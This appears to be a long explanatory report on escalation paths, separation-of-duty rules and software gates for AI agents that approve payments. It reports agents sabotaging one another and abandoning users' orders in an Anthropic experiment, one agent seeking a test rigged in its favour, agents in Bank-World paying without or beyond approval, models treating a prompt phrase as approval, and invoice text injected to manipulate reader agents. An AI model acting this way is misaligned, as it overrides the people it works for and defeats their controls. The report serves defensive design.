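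Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October, GitHub (2026) released a similar feature for its Copilot agent, in which a model lets clearly safe requests proceed and sends the rest to the user. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can also let Copilot approve proposed code changes, although this is off by default.

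The accounts manager has no time to read the 696 payments that all three reviewers approve. The payments company could have an extra agent, running on a different model, read each one for about $1 and send the manager only those it objects to. If it objected to 2% of the good payments, it would add about 14 cases a month to the manager's queue, and the total cost would be about $1,500. The check would be worth paying for if the agent caught at least one in forty of the bad payments and the manager then stopped them. It may not catch many, since three other agents have already missed them.

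### Whether agents know when to ask

Agents can also decide when to escalate themselves, but they differ greatly in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, with a hint about how accurate such predictions usually are, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

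GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, so it often acted without escalating when it was barely more likely to be right than wrong. The smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time at 91%. For two other models, the fitted threshold was above 100%, meaning that they tended to escalate however accurate they were. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. When no accuracy was stated, models overestimated their own in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

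DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct this in two models. They told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes escalating the better choice when accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
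| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision left out of the training. Without the hint, the trained model's score fell to about 84%, because it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of error.

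These models are small or dated, and current ones may be better at self-assessment. But some models, like the two small ones in Ali's tests, never output a request for help. The payments software should therefore apply the cost rule itself, using the reviewers' votes and measured error rates. A reviewer's request for help can also trigger escalation.

An agent that does ask for help also has to choose the moment. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an *optimal stopping problem*, in which someone repeatedly chooses between stopping now and paying for one more piece of information. A cheap junior model works on a task, keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success, and can hand the task to a more expensive senior model at any step. At the last step, it should hand over if its chance of success is below

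*q* − γ ÷ *L*,

where *q* is the chance that the senior succeeds, γ is the cost of handing over and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. If the senior is always right, this is the same as the cost rule. If the senior is right 98% of the time on every kind of case, a decision with $20,000 at stake should go up only when the chance of error is above 2.3%, instead of 0.3%.

Before the last step, a reviewer can do better by gathering more information than by escalating immediately. Suppose a $20,000 payment has a 2% chance of being bad. Sending it straight to a person who never errs costs $60. The reviewer could instead spend $1 to check the account's history and escalate only if the check flags the payment. If the check flags 95% of bad payments and 5% of good ones, the expected cost is about $25, made up of $1 for the check, $4 for human review and $20 for bad payments that get through.

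In Shaikh's simulation, a junior that ignored the value of waiting escalated 68% of tasks and ended with 93.4% right. A junior following the optimal rule escalated 40%, ended with 96.0% right and cost less. The main danger was a junior that was wrong but looked confident. When 30% of its failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior asked for help less often.

Shaikh also tested two small coding models on 257 programming tasks, using a fixed threshold instead of the optimal rule. Handing tasks to the senior partway through reached 75% accuracy with 30.2% less computation than letting the junior finish first. But the senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed. Escalating to another agent helps less when that agent makes the same mistakes, so the payments company's extra agent should run on a different model from the reviewers.

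### Disputes that nobody has authority to settle

An experiment by Anthropic shows what can happen when agents disagree with no higher authority to decide. Three agents running the same model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Each model had 120 four-hour runs. Anthropic classed a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed how to end the conflict.

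Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs still ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable agents were not consistently more peaceful, since those on the Mythos models often shut the others out before making peace. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents asked for a person to step in, but Anthropic gives no count.

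When agents settle a conflict among themselves, they can end up making a decision that belongs to someone else. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' orders. One agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The users, or someone with authority over all of them, should have made the choice. Likewise, if one payments rule requires paying an invoice before the budget year ends and another requires waiting for a signed contract, the reviewers should refer the conflict to the finance director, who has authority over both rules, rather than bargain over it.

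### The escalation path for the payments committee

Whoever receives an escalated request must not report to the party who made it. An accounts manager who refuses the finance director's own purchase risks losing their job, so that request should go to the chief executive, and the chief executive's purchases should go to the board. A similar conflict can arise with agents. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, so they give the approval decision to a separate agent.

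The accounts manager also approves changes to suppliers' bank details. If an escalated payment is to an account the manager recently approved, the finance director should review it, because the manager would be checking their own decision. The software should choose the reviewer from these rules so that the buyer can't pick a lenient one.

The case file should describe the effects of the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge. Prompts typically showed a command without its effects. The payments file should start with the amount, the recipient, whether the account is new and whether the company could get the money back. It should then give the reason for the escalation, each reviewer's verdict and evidence, the deadline, and what happens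 if nobody answers.

Reviewers may also pay more attention to a case when its file contains more information. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, although this may be because they have stronger opinions about plans.

If nobody answers a request, the company can pay, refuse or keep waiting. *SPOQ* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, lets its operator set a similar fallback and pass unanswered questions to a second person. For a payment with two approvals, paying by default costs $124 on average and refusing costs $398, if unanswered requests are no more likely to be bad than others. But if the company pays when nobody answers, a fraudster has a reason to send requests when the accounts manager is away or overloaded. Refusing becomes cheaper once about 2% of unanswered requests are bad, roughly three times the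 usual share.

A refusal is also easier to undo than a payment, because the buyer can resubmit the request. But refusal by default lets a receiver block a payment by ignoring the case. The case should therefore pass to a second person before it lapses, and the audit log should record who failed to answer.

| Trigger | Receiver | Time limit | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment over $50,000 with at least two approvals | Finance director | Three working days | Chief executive for two days, then the request lapses |
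| Two approvals and one refusal, if selected by the software | Accounts manager | Three working days | Finance director for two days, then the request lapses |
| The extra agent objects to a payment that all three approved | Accounts manager | Three working days | Finance director for two days, then the request lapses |
| A reviewer cannot tell or asks for help | Accounts manager | Three working days | Finance director for two days, then the request lapses |
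| Rules conflict, or leave nobody who may decide | Finance director | Five working days | Chief executive for two days, then the request lapses |
| The committee refuses the same invoice three times | Accounts manager | None | The invoice stays blocked |
| A reviewer returns no verdict | The software, which restarts the reviewer | One hour | The request waits and the administrator gets an alert |

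This gives the accounts manager a new right to refuse a payment that two reviewers have approved, but not to release one with fewer than two approvals. The software selects enough of the 232 payments with one refusal to keep the manager's total at about four cases a day. It picks them at random, with larger payments more likely to be chosen, so that a fraudster can't be sure of avoiding human review. At that rate, the simple queue model predicts that about 5% of cases will take longer than three days and pass to the finance director.

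A reviewer that returns no verdict does not trigger a human review. If it did, an outage at the model's provider could send the accounts manager 49 requests a day, almost ten times as many as one person can read.

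## Writing rules that keep duties apart

The payments software must never escalate a payment to anyone with a stake in the decision. No program can check whether someone "has a stake", but if it keeps a record of approvals, it can check whether they approved the supplier's bank details in the last 90 days. To enforce separation of duties, the company has to restate the rule as checkable conditions on parties, steps and records.

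### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

*Static separation* means that the same party never holds two given roles. If "buyer" and "reviewer" exclude each other, an agent registered as a buyer cannot be a reviewer on any case. A program can check this from the register alone, before any case arrives.

*Dynamic separation* lets one party hold both roles but not act in both in the same case. An employee could request a laptop and approve a colleague's request, but could not approve their own. To enforce this, the program needs a record of who took each step. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr show that standard role-based access control, which gives people permissions through their roles, cannot express such a rule without that kind of record.

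*History-based separation* makes a party's permissions depend on what it did earlier, perhaps in another case, as the 90-day rule does. Simon and Zurko (1997) introduced the term in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* for rules that let one party take several steps on an order but not all of them. They also point out that the sequence of steps can matter. Either approval may come first, but both must follow a complete request. Otherwise a reviewer could approve a payment before the buyer had filled in the amount.

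Simon and Zurko consider static separation unrealistic for human organisations, because people often have good reasons to act in two roles. That objection is weaker for agents, since a company can add a separate agent for each role at little cost. Static rules therefore suit the payments agents. The accounts manager and finance director need dynamic and history-based rules, because they each hold several rights.

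The main US standard for role-based access control uses "dynamic separation" to mean a weaker rule that only bans using two conflicting roles in the same session. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, explain why this does not separate duties. A user can log in as a buyer, request a payment, log out, and log in again as an approver. An agent's session may last only minutes, so one agent could take every step in separate sessions and still comply.

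Li and colleagues also distinguish the goal from the rules meant to achieve it. The goal is that a task should need at least *k* parties, so no *k* − 1 parties together may hold all the permissions it requires. In their example, a purchase involves ordering, recording the invoice, confirming delivery and paying, and the company wants at least three people to take part. Alice can confirm deliveries and pay, and Bob can order and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, but the two of them can complete the purchase.

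Whether exclusive roles achieve the goal depends on the permissions behind each role. Barring buyers from being reviewers achieves little if the buyer role includes the right to edit stored votes. Li and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of exclusions guarantees the goal is coNP-complete, even if the goal is only that nobody can complete the task alone. This means no known method is fast on every large case. But a program can easily check whether anyone can complete the task alone with the permissions they currently hold, by listing each party's permissions and seeing whether any one list covers the whole task. The payments company should run this check whenever it changes a permission.

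Static rules can also fail when roles change during a case. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, Bob orders goods, loses the right to order, and then gains the right to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both rights at once. An administrator could switch an agent's role in the same way within seconds. The payments company can prevent this by barring agents from any case opened before their latest role change.

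### The Chinese Wall rule

Some rules separate parties to protect information. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule for financial analysts whose firm advises competing companies. The firm groups its files by client and puts competing clients in the same conflict class. An analyst may start with any file. After opening Oil Company A's file, the analyst may open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the rule would have closed Oil Company A's file instead.

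The firm needs at least as many analysts as there are clients in its largest conflict class, and it may need more. If five analysts work for five different car makers and all of them also choose Oil Company A, nobody is left to advise Oil Company B.

Suppose the payments company has buyer agents negotiate with three competing hauliers. It needs at least three agents, and it has to decide what counts as a separate agent. Brewer and Nash apply their rule to human users, not to each combination of user and program, because otherwise a user could open two competitors' files by using two programs. A person would remember both files, but an agent carries information between runs only through stored text. Two runs of the same model can therefore count as two parties under this rule if their memories are separate, but two agents that share a notes folder should count as one.

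Information can also leak through a third file. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another may read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let a party write to a client's file only if that party cannot read any other client's information, except information disguised so that nobody can tell whom it concerns. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, considers this rule very restrictive and proposes adding new walls as information moves.

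On the payments committee, an entry in the file of precedents such as "haulier A charges $900 a day for waiting time" would reveal a competitor's price to every agent that reads it. The accounts manager should therefore remove names and prices from each precedent before approving it.

### Whether every step still has someone to take it

Every rule reduces the number of ways to staff a case, and too many can leave a case that nobody is allowed to finish. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* describes this as a denial of service. The *workflow satisfiability problem* is the problem of deciding whether every step can be assigned to a permitted party without breaking a rule. Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) review research on this and related problems in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*.

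A simplified payments process has four steps: check the supplier, request the payment, approve it and pay. Three agents, A, B and C, can each take any step, but no agent can take two steps in a row. Any of the three can check the supplier, and each later step can go to either of the two agents that did not take the previous one. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 valid assignments.

Suppose A and B have the same *controller*, the person who can change an agent's instructions, model or credentials, and the rule counts controllers instead of agents. The steps must then alternate between C and the other two. If C checks the supplier and approves, A or B can take each of the other steps, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 assignments. If C requests and pays instead, there are four more, for a total of eight.

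| Situation | Valid assignments |
| --- | --- |
| No separation rule | 81 |
| Neighbouring steps need different agents | 24 |
| Neighbouring steps need different controllers; A and B share one | 8 |
| The same, after C fails | 0 |

If C fails, the case has to go to a person who does not control A or B. That person can check the supplier and approve, leaving A and B to request and pay. The software should not fall back on a rule that only counts agents, because an intruder who controlled A and B could then get a payment through by disabling C.

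The neighbour rule also allows the same agent to request and pay, as happens in 12 of the 24 assignments. Requiring different agents for those two steps leaves the other 12. But if the rule requires different controllers rather than different agents, requesting, approving and paying need three controllers. A, B and C have only two between them, so no assignment passes.

How much a fourth agent helps depends on its controller. Under C's controller, it raises the number of assignments from 8 to 32, and 8 remain after the loss of any one agent. Under the controller of A and B, it raises the number to 18, but none remain if C fails. Li, Wang and Tripunitara, in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, propose making this kind of backup an explicit requirement. For example, a policy could require that *d* separate teams can still do the work after any *s* users drop out.

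In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li distinguish users who are absent before a case starts, users who leave for good during it, and users who may come back. The payments software can wait out a short outage at a model's provider, but should escalate immediately if the company has withdrawn an agent for misconduct.

According to *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2015), software must also check before each step in a case that the party is authorised and that somebody can still complete the remaining steps. Suppose only C has the bank credentials. If C approves a request, nobody can pay it, because A and B lack the credentials and C may not take two steps in a row. So the software should stop C from approving the request, even though the approval breaks no rule.

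A program can solve the example by trying all 81 assignments. The general problem is NP-hard, and trying every assignment becomes impractical as the number of steps and agents grows. Four steps and 50 agents give about 6 million assignments, which a computer can check quickly, but ten steps and 1,000 agents give 10³⁰. Crampton and colleagues use a faster method that first decides which steps should share a party and then looks for parties to fit. Four steps can be grouped in 15 ways and ten steps in 115,975, however many agents there are. The method also works for rules that count groups of agents, such as departments, so it can handle rules that count controllers.

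One theoretical lower bound on the running time of such methods no longer has support. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (2012) derived it by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The NP-hardness results still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

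### What "different" should mean for agents

Wang and Li note that two people are much more likely to collude if they are close relatives, so a rule may need to require "no conflict of interest" instead of just "different people". Simon and Zurko point out that one user may have several accounts, so duties must be separated between users, "not just principals" (their word for the accounts). A rule for agents could require at least seven things to be different.

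| What must differ | Failure it prevents | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | An agent approves its own request under the same name | An entry in a register |
| Credentials | A buyer uses the payer's access to make a transfer | More keys to issue, protect and replace |
| Memory | One false note misleads both agents, or confidential facts pass between them | Repeated reading, and lessons that only one agent has learned |
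| Model | Both agents miss a forgery because they have the same blind spot | Another supplier, separate testing and perhaps a weaker reviewer |
| Instructions | One badly worded instruction misdirects both agents | Two sets to write and test, and less consistent decisions |
| Controller | One dishonest administrator or intruder steers both agents | Another administrator, or a second person to release every edit |
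| Owner | One organisation's management directs both agents | A contract, shared data and slower decisions |

One of these differences cannot substitute for another. Running two reviewers on different models does not protect against an administrator who can edit both. Two agents with different controllers can still miss the same forgery. Even different models share many errors, as the voting measurements showed.

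Agents with different owners may still have the same controller, because two companies can hire the same contractor to run their agents. A rule that requires both different owners and different controllers has to check owner and controller separately.

Each extra requirement also makes a case harder to staff. Suppose A and C run on the same model, and neighbouring steps must differ in model as well as controller. Then only B and C can handle neighbouring steps, which reduces the eight assignments to two. The company can use only two of its three agents, and losing either one stops every payment.

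The payments company has one administrator for its buyer, reviewer and payer agents, so a rule requiring different controllers would block every payment. If a second person has to release each edit, the rule can instead require that no single person can change two agents whose duties must stay apart. This protects the company from a dishonest administrator acting alone, but not from one who colludes with the person who releases the edits.

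The rule has to apply among the approving votes as well as between successive steps. Otherwise, someone who controls two reviewers could send in a forged invoice from outside. An honest buyer may then request the payment, the two reviewers would approve it, and an honest payer would pay it.

The payments company should also give every agent its own identity and credentials. Its reviewers already have separate memories because they start each case afresh. The company should use different models or instructions only where tests show that they improve decisions. Giving the agents different owners would add little, since the company is protecting its own money.

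### Circles and copies

Suppose agent A approves B's requests, B approves C's and C approves A's. No agent approves its own request, so all three arrangements satisfy a rule that the requester and approver must differ. But if one intruder controls all three agents, or each agent routinely approves its peers' work, the approvals offer no protection.

The company cannot ban approval circles within a closed group whose members all need approval from one another. Because the group is finite, a path from any member to its approver, then to that approver's approver, and so on, must eventually return to a member it has already passed. Avoiding circles therefore requires someone who approves requests but never makes them, or someone outside the group.

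The payments reviewers fill that role for the buyer because they never request payments. For employees' purchases, the company can require an approver senior to the requester, with the board at the top, as on the escalation path.

Some teams of agents have no choice but to review one another's work. For such cases, Simon and Zurko describe Clark and Wilson's suggestion to choose the participants at random, so that collusion succeeds only by chance. If three of ten agents are colluding and one of them makes a request, a randomly chosen approver is one of its partners 2/9 of the time, or 22%. If the request needs two approvals, both approvers are its partners 2/9 × 1/8 = 2.8% of the time. These odds hold only if the requester cannot resubmit a refused request to get a new draw.

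An agent that can start other agents may not need a partner to get its request approved, because it can start a copy of itself with a new name and credentials. A rule that compares only names and credentials will let the copy approve the request. The company should therefore let only the administrator register voting agents, with a second person's approval, and should count every copy as the same party as the agent that started it. An agent may use ten copies to read a long contract, but the agent and its copies share one vote.

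*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches fixed labels to agents and applies rules to those labels. If the labels identified each agent's controller and the agent that started it, a program could recognise copies.

Ji and colleagues also discuss the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with less access gets a program with extensive access to act for it. A buyer could cause this by falsely telling the payer that the reviewers have approved a request. A rule that only checks that the buyer and payer are different parties would allow the payment, so the rule must also require a recorded approval of that particular request.

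### The rules for the payments committee

The company can now write its main separation rules in a form that a program can check.

| Rule | Kind | Record the program needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent holds two of the roles buyer, reviewer, payer and auditor | Static | Register of roles |
| Nobody can change, alone, two agents whose duties must stay apart | Static | Who can edit each agent |
| Two different reviewers approve the request after it is complete and before the payer pays | Dynamic | Steps taken in the case |
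| Nobody reviews a payment for a purchase they asked for | Dynamic | Who asked for the purchase |
| Nobody reviews a payment requested by someone they report to | Dynamic | Who asked for the purchase, and reporting lines |
| Nobody reviews a payment to an account they approved in the last 90 days | History-based | Past approvals of bank details |
| An agent that changes roles takes no part in cases opened earlier | History-based | Dates of role changes |
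| An agent that has read one haulier's confidential prices does not negotiate with a competitor | Chinese Wall | Files each agent has read, and which suppliers compete |

Before adopting the rules, the company should use a program to test them on ordinary cases and awkward ones, such as a purchase by the accounts manager while the finance director is away. If no assignment of people to tasks satisfies the rules, the company can name another reviewer in advance instead of making an exception under pressure.

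### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can edit the rules without another person's approval can remove the separation of duties without breaking a rule. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design, AAM/5C, that guards against this. Agents cannot write to the store where the rules are kept. A person called the Policy Engineer drafts each change. Two other people must sign any change that gives agents more freedom, such as a higher spending limit: the Intent Architect, who sets the business goals and the limits of the agents' autonomy, and the Policy Auditor, who checks the rules and how they are applied. The auditor may not draft rules in the area they audit.

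A change that restricts agents needs approval from only one of the two signatories and takes effect immediately. Goujon argues that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. The signatory acting alone can only apply restrictions that the signed rules already provide for, such as lowering a limit, and the usual drafting and double signature follow afterwards. The design is conceptual, and Goujon reports no measurements.

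The payments company could adopt much of this. Its table of decision rights already requires the finance director to propose changes to the table and the chief executive to approve them. The same two people could sign any change that loosens a separation rule, and either could tighten a rule alone. But tightening can be expensive, since refusing every payment would cost the company $380,000 a month. A restriction imposed by one person should expire after a few days unless the other confirms it.

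A program can check whether a change loosens the rules by listing the valid assignments before and after. If every assignment valid under the new rules was already valid under the old ones, the change does not loosen them. Replacing "different agents" with "different controllers" passes this test in the four-step example, because the eight remaining assignments are all among the original 24. Changing the rule back would allow 16 more, so it would need both signatures. The company should run the test on its full register of agents and people, because a small example may miss an assignment that the new rules allow.

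A looser rule should apply only to cases opened after the change. Otherwise two signatories could loosen a rule to release a payment it was blocking. Even with this limit, they could loosen the rule first and then submit a fraudulent invoice. Goujon acknowledges that AAM/5C has no strong defence against an insider who signs a malicious rule. The payments company could delay any looser rule by a week and have the software notify the board. The board can already veto changes to the table of decision rights, and it should be able to veto changes to these rules too.

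## Enforcing the rules in software

Recent tests suggest that the agents would often break the payments company's separation rules if it relied on instructions alone to enforce them. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, the agent had to request approval for certain payments and wait for the answer. Agents made such payments in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 (16%). They paid without approval in 31 attempts, paid too much in five, and paid $20.47 less than the approved amount in another five. Grok 4.7 never broke the rule, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each broke it in 11 to 17 attempts.

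In one attempt, Gemini read that its request for a higher amount was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although it had approval for only $43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for approval.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, concludes that a prompt is "a request, not an enforcement mechanism". Jing gave three models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, a prompt that required approval before any dangerous action, then had each model decide five times whether to carry out each of 150 actions. Together the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions (349 of 447 decisions). That figure overstates how often they acted without asking, because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent may grant its own request. But one model treated the words "please execute this" as approval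 and never refused anything. Repeated decisions on the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

The company therefore needs programs that run outside the models and that the agents cannot alter.

### Separate credentials and typed requests

Each agent should have its own credentials, with access only to what its role requires. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested Skilder, their own company's product, which gives an agent only the tools for the roles it has taken on. In one simulated case, a user told a support agent to delete some accounts and said that a manager had approved it verbally. A destructive command ran in 23 of 60 trials when the agent had every tool, and in three trials when a coordinator could call on separate specialist agents. None ran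 when either Skilder or a simple list of permitted specialists blocked access to the administrator's tools.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, build a system for running agents around this principle. At start-up, the system creates a token for each permission an agent has, and any operation on files, programs or the network requires the matching token. The system hides any tool for which the agent has no token. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker has already taken over the model through something it read. The model can then do anything its permissions allow, so the permissions have to be narrow.

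In the payments company, even the payer agent should not be able to read the bank password. A small program, the *executor*, can hold the password and make the transfers, and the payer can only ask it to pay. Nobody can then talk the payer into revealing the password or using it somewhere else.

The payer should submit a *typed request*, a form with fixed fields that each accept only one kind of value. Jing's system also accepts ordinary text commands, which are harder to check because there are many ways to write the same action. A form with a field for the account number avoids that problem.

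*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a form for financial actions. The form names the agent, the person who answers for it, the amount, the recipient, the payment system and an expiry time. The agent may attach its reasoning, but the reasoning does not affect whether the action goes ahead.

Suppose the buyer asks to pay Northfield Paper $10,000 for invoice 2207 by ordinary bank transfer to the account ending 3310. The request needs a separate field for the payment method because the company can sometimes reverse an ordinary transfer but can never reverse a Fedwire payment.

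The buyer fills in the form from an invoice that anyone could have written, and the invoice may contain text meant to manipulate the agent that reads it. To limit this, L3M has a program hand the document to a new agent that has no access to anything else, ask it one question, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A manipulated reader can give the wrong answer, but it cannot pass an instruction on to the agent that acts. An invoice reader needs a less restricted output because it has to return an amount and an account number. A forger could still get a false account number into the request, but the reviewers and the supplier register can catch that.

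### The policy gate

A *policy gate* is a program outside the model that uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or escalate each proposed action. For the Northfield payment, the gate runs the fixed check for duplicates and mismatched accounts, confirms that Northfield's total for the past 30 days stays under $50,000, and applies the separation-of-duties rules.

The gate also has to wait for all three verdicts. Otherwise, the payment could go out before the third reviewer submits proof that it would breach a contract.

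A gate can also enforce the order of steps. In another test by Stettler and colleagues, company policy required a support agent to open a ticket, offer an extension and then offer a credit before it paid a refund. Agents that had only read the policy paid too early in 5 to 18 of 30 trials, depending on how they received their tools. When a program enforced the order, none did. An ordinary gateway with the same rule prevented early refunds as well as Skilder did, and its agents completed 27 of 30 tasks correctly, compared with 24 for Skilder's. The protection came from the rule, which a company can add to whatever system it already uses.

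Blocking an action can also leave the task unfinished. The two gates blocked a premature refund in 20 trials, but the agent went on to make a valid one in only 14 of them. The software should therefore tell the buyer which condition failed when it refuses an action. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, found that structured feedback after a refusal raised the number of attacked tasks that agents completed safely from 9 to 37 out of 100. Prompting the agents to replan from the stated reason raised it to 55. The company need not give the supplier the reason, since a fraudster could use it to improve the next invoice.

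If the gate cannot reach the records it needs, it should refuse. Gong and colleagues recommend planning a manual route before an outage, with its own approvers and records. Without one, staff will probably invent a way around the gate when it fails.

### Approvals that fit only one payment

A *bound approval* is a reviewer's approval that is valid for one exact action and can be used only once. If the approval were just a message containing the word "approved", someone could attach it to a different payment or use it twice.

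The binding relies on a *digest*, a short number that a program computes from a text. Changing one character gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. The Northfield payment would go through these steps:

1. The gate writes the request in a standard form and computes its digest.
2. Each reviewer that approves the request signs the digest with its own secret key.
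3. The gate checks the signatures and the rules, then issues an approval that contains the digest, an expiry date and a serial number.
4. The executor computes the digest again from the payment it is about to make and compares the two.
5. If they match and the approval is unexpired and unused, the executor marks it as used and pays.

The table shows what happens if the payment changes along the way.

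| What reaches the executor | Check that fails | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 for invoice 2207 to the account ending 3310 | None | The executor pays |
| The same payment to an account ending 8842 | Digest | Refusal |
| The same payment for $12,000 | Digest | Refusal |
| The same payment through Fedwire | Digest | Refusal |
| The approved payment, sent again with the same approval | Approval already used | Refusal |
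| The approved payment, sent after the expiry date | Expiry | Refusal |

L3M uses the same technique for software. An agent may edit the file that controls how a program gets built, but only a person can approve the file. The approval is a digest of the exact version the person read, so any later edit cancels it. For larger jobs, one agent writes and compiles a program but cannot run it, and a second agent can run the program but not change it.

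This split between writing, approving and running corresponds to the buyer, the reviewers and the executor. Eisenach and colleagues also prove some individual checks mathematically, including one that no agent can grant itself permissions. They do not claim to prove that a whole session is safe.

### Signatures from two of three reviewers

The gate enforces the two-of-three voting rule by counting valid signatures from different registered reviewers. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of such a counter, which rejected approvals that had too few signatures or used one key twice. The counter also reported "too few signatures" and "invalid signature" as separate errors, which helps an operator tell a missing reviewer from an attack.

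There are two main ways to build the counter. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses the simpler one, which checks each signature separately and counts those from trusted signers. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains the other, a threshold signature. Each party holds a share of one key, and any group of the required size can together produce a single signature that looks like an ordinary one from one signer. The payments company should choose separate signatures because it needs to know which reviewers approved each payment to measure the errors they share.

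*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a signature rule by its *authority cut*, the smallest number of signers an intruder must control to get a false claim through. The cut is one if a single signature is enough, two under a two-of-three rule, and three for payments over $50,000, which need two reviewers and the finance director. In a test with Llama 4 Maverick, false claims got through every time the intruder held enough keys to meet the cut, and never otherwise.

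Requiring signatures from several reviewers forces an attacker to compromise more than one party only if a different party controls each key. If an administrator stores all three reviewers' keys on one server, compromising that server is enough. Someone who can edit two reviewers' instructions can get their signatures without their keys, so the safeguard also depends on a second person approving every edit before it takes effect.

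Agents should not check the signatures themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested four models on requests with invalid approvals. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick tried to go ahead in 52% and 54% of trials, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. A program that checked the signatures blocked every attempt, as its design guaranteed.

A valid signature can also lead an agent to act on a false claim. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues attached authenticated authority to a claim, which made Claude Sonnet 5 between 33 and 42 percentage points more likely to act on it when it was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the signature did not help the model tell true claims from false ones.

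### The executor's second check

The executor repeats the gate's comparison because a payment can change between approval and transfer. Gong and colleagues tested this with 36 scripted attacks on three set-ups. An agent with direct access to payments let all 36 through. A set-up that checked each request once, before execution, let 20 through. It stopped payments that were over the limit or had no approval, but it missed changes made after the check, repeated use of an approval, outdated policies, and injected text that overrode the check. The third set-up, which used bound approvals and a second check at the point of payment, stopped all 36. All three set-ups accepted the eight valid requests.

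That test used no language model, and Gong and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defences. It shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

Jing compared two versions of one system that differed only in whether they included the second check. Adding the check raised the number of blocked attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval from 19 of 31 (61.3%) to 28 of 31 (90.3%).

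### Two approvals for one payment

Single-use approvals do not prevent every double payment. Suppose the executor pays Northfield, but the bank's confirmation gets lost. The payer cannot confirm that the payment went through, so it submits the request again. If the gate issues a new approval, the company pays twice even though each approval was used only once.

Xu and colleagues found that agents often repeat a request for a high-risk action when the outcome is uncertain. They tested three families of models on 282 such actions, in 10,152 runs. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of all runs and in 58% of runs where the confirmation was lost.

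Their remedy is to keep a lasting record of the authorisation, separate from the approvals issued under it. If the payer asks again, the gate finds the existing record instead of creating a new one. Before contacting the bank, the executor marks the record as "prepared" and attaches a fixed payment key to the transfer. If the confirmation is lost, the executor retries with the same key. A bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result and does not pay again.

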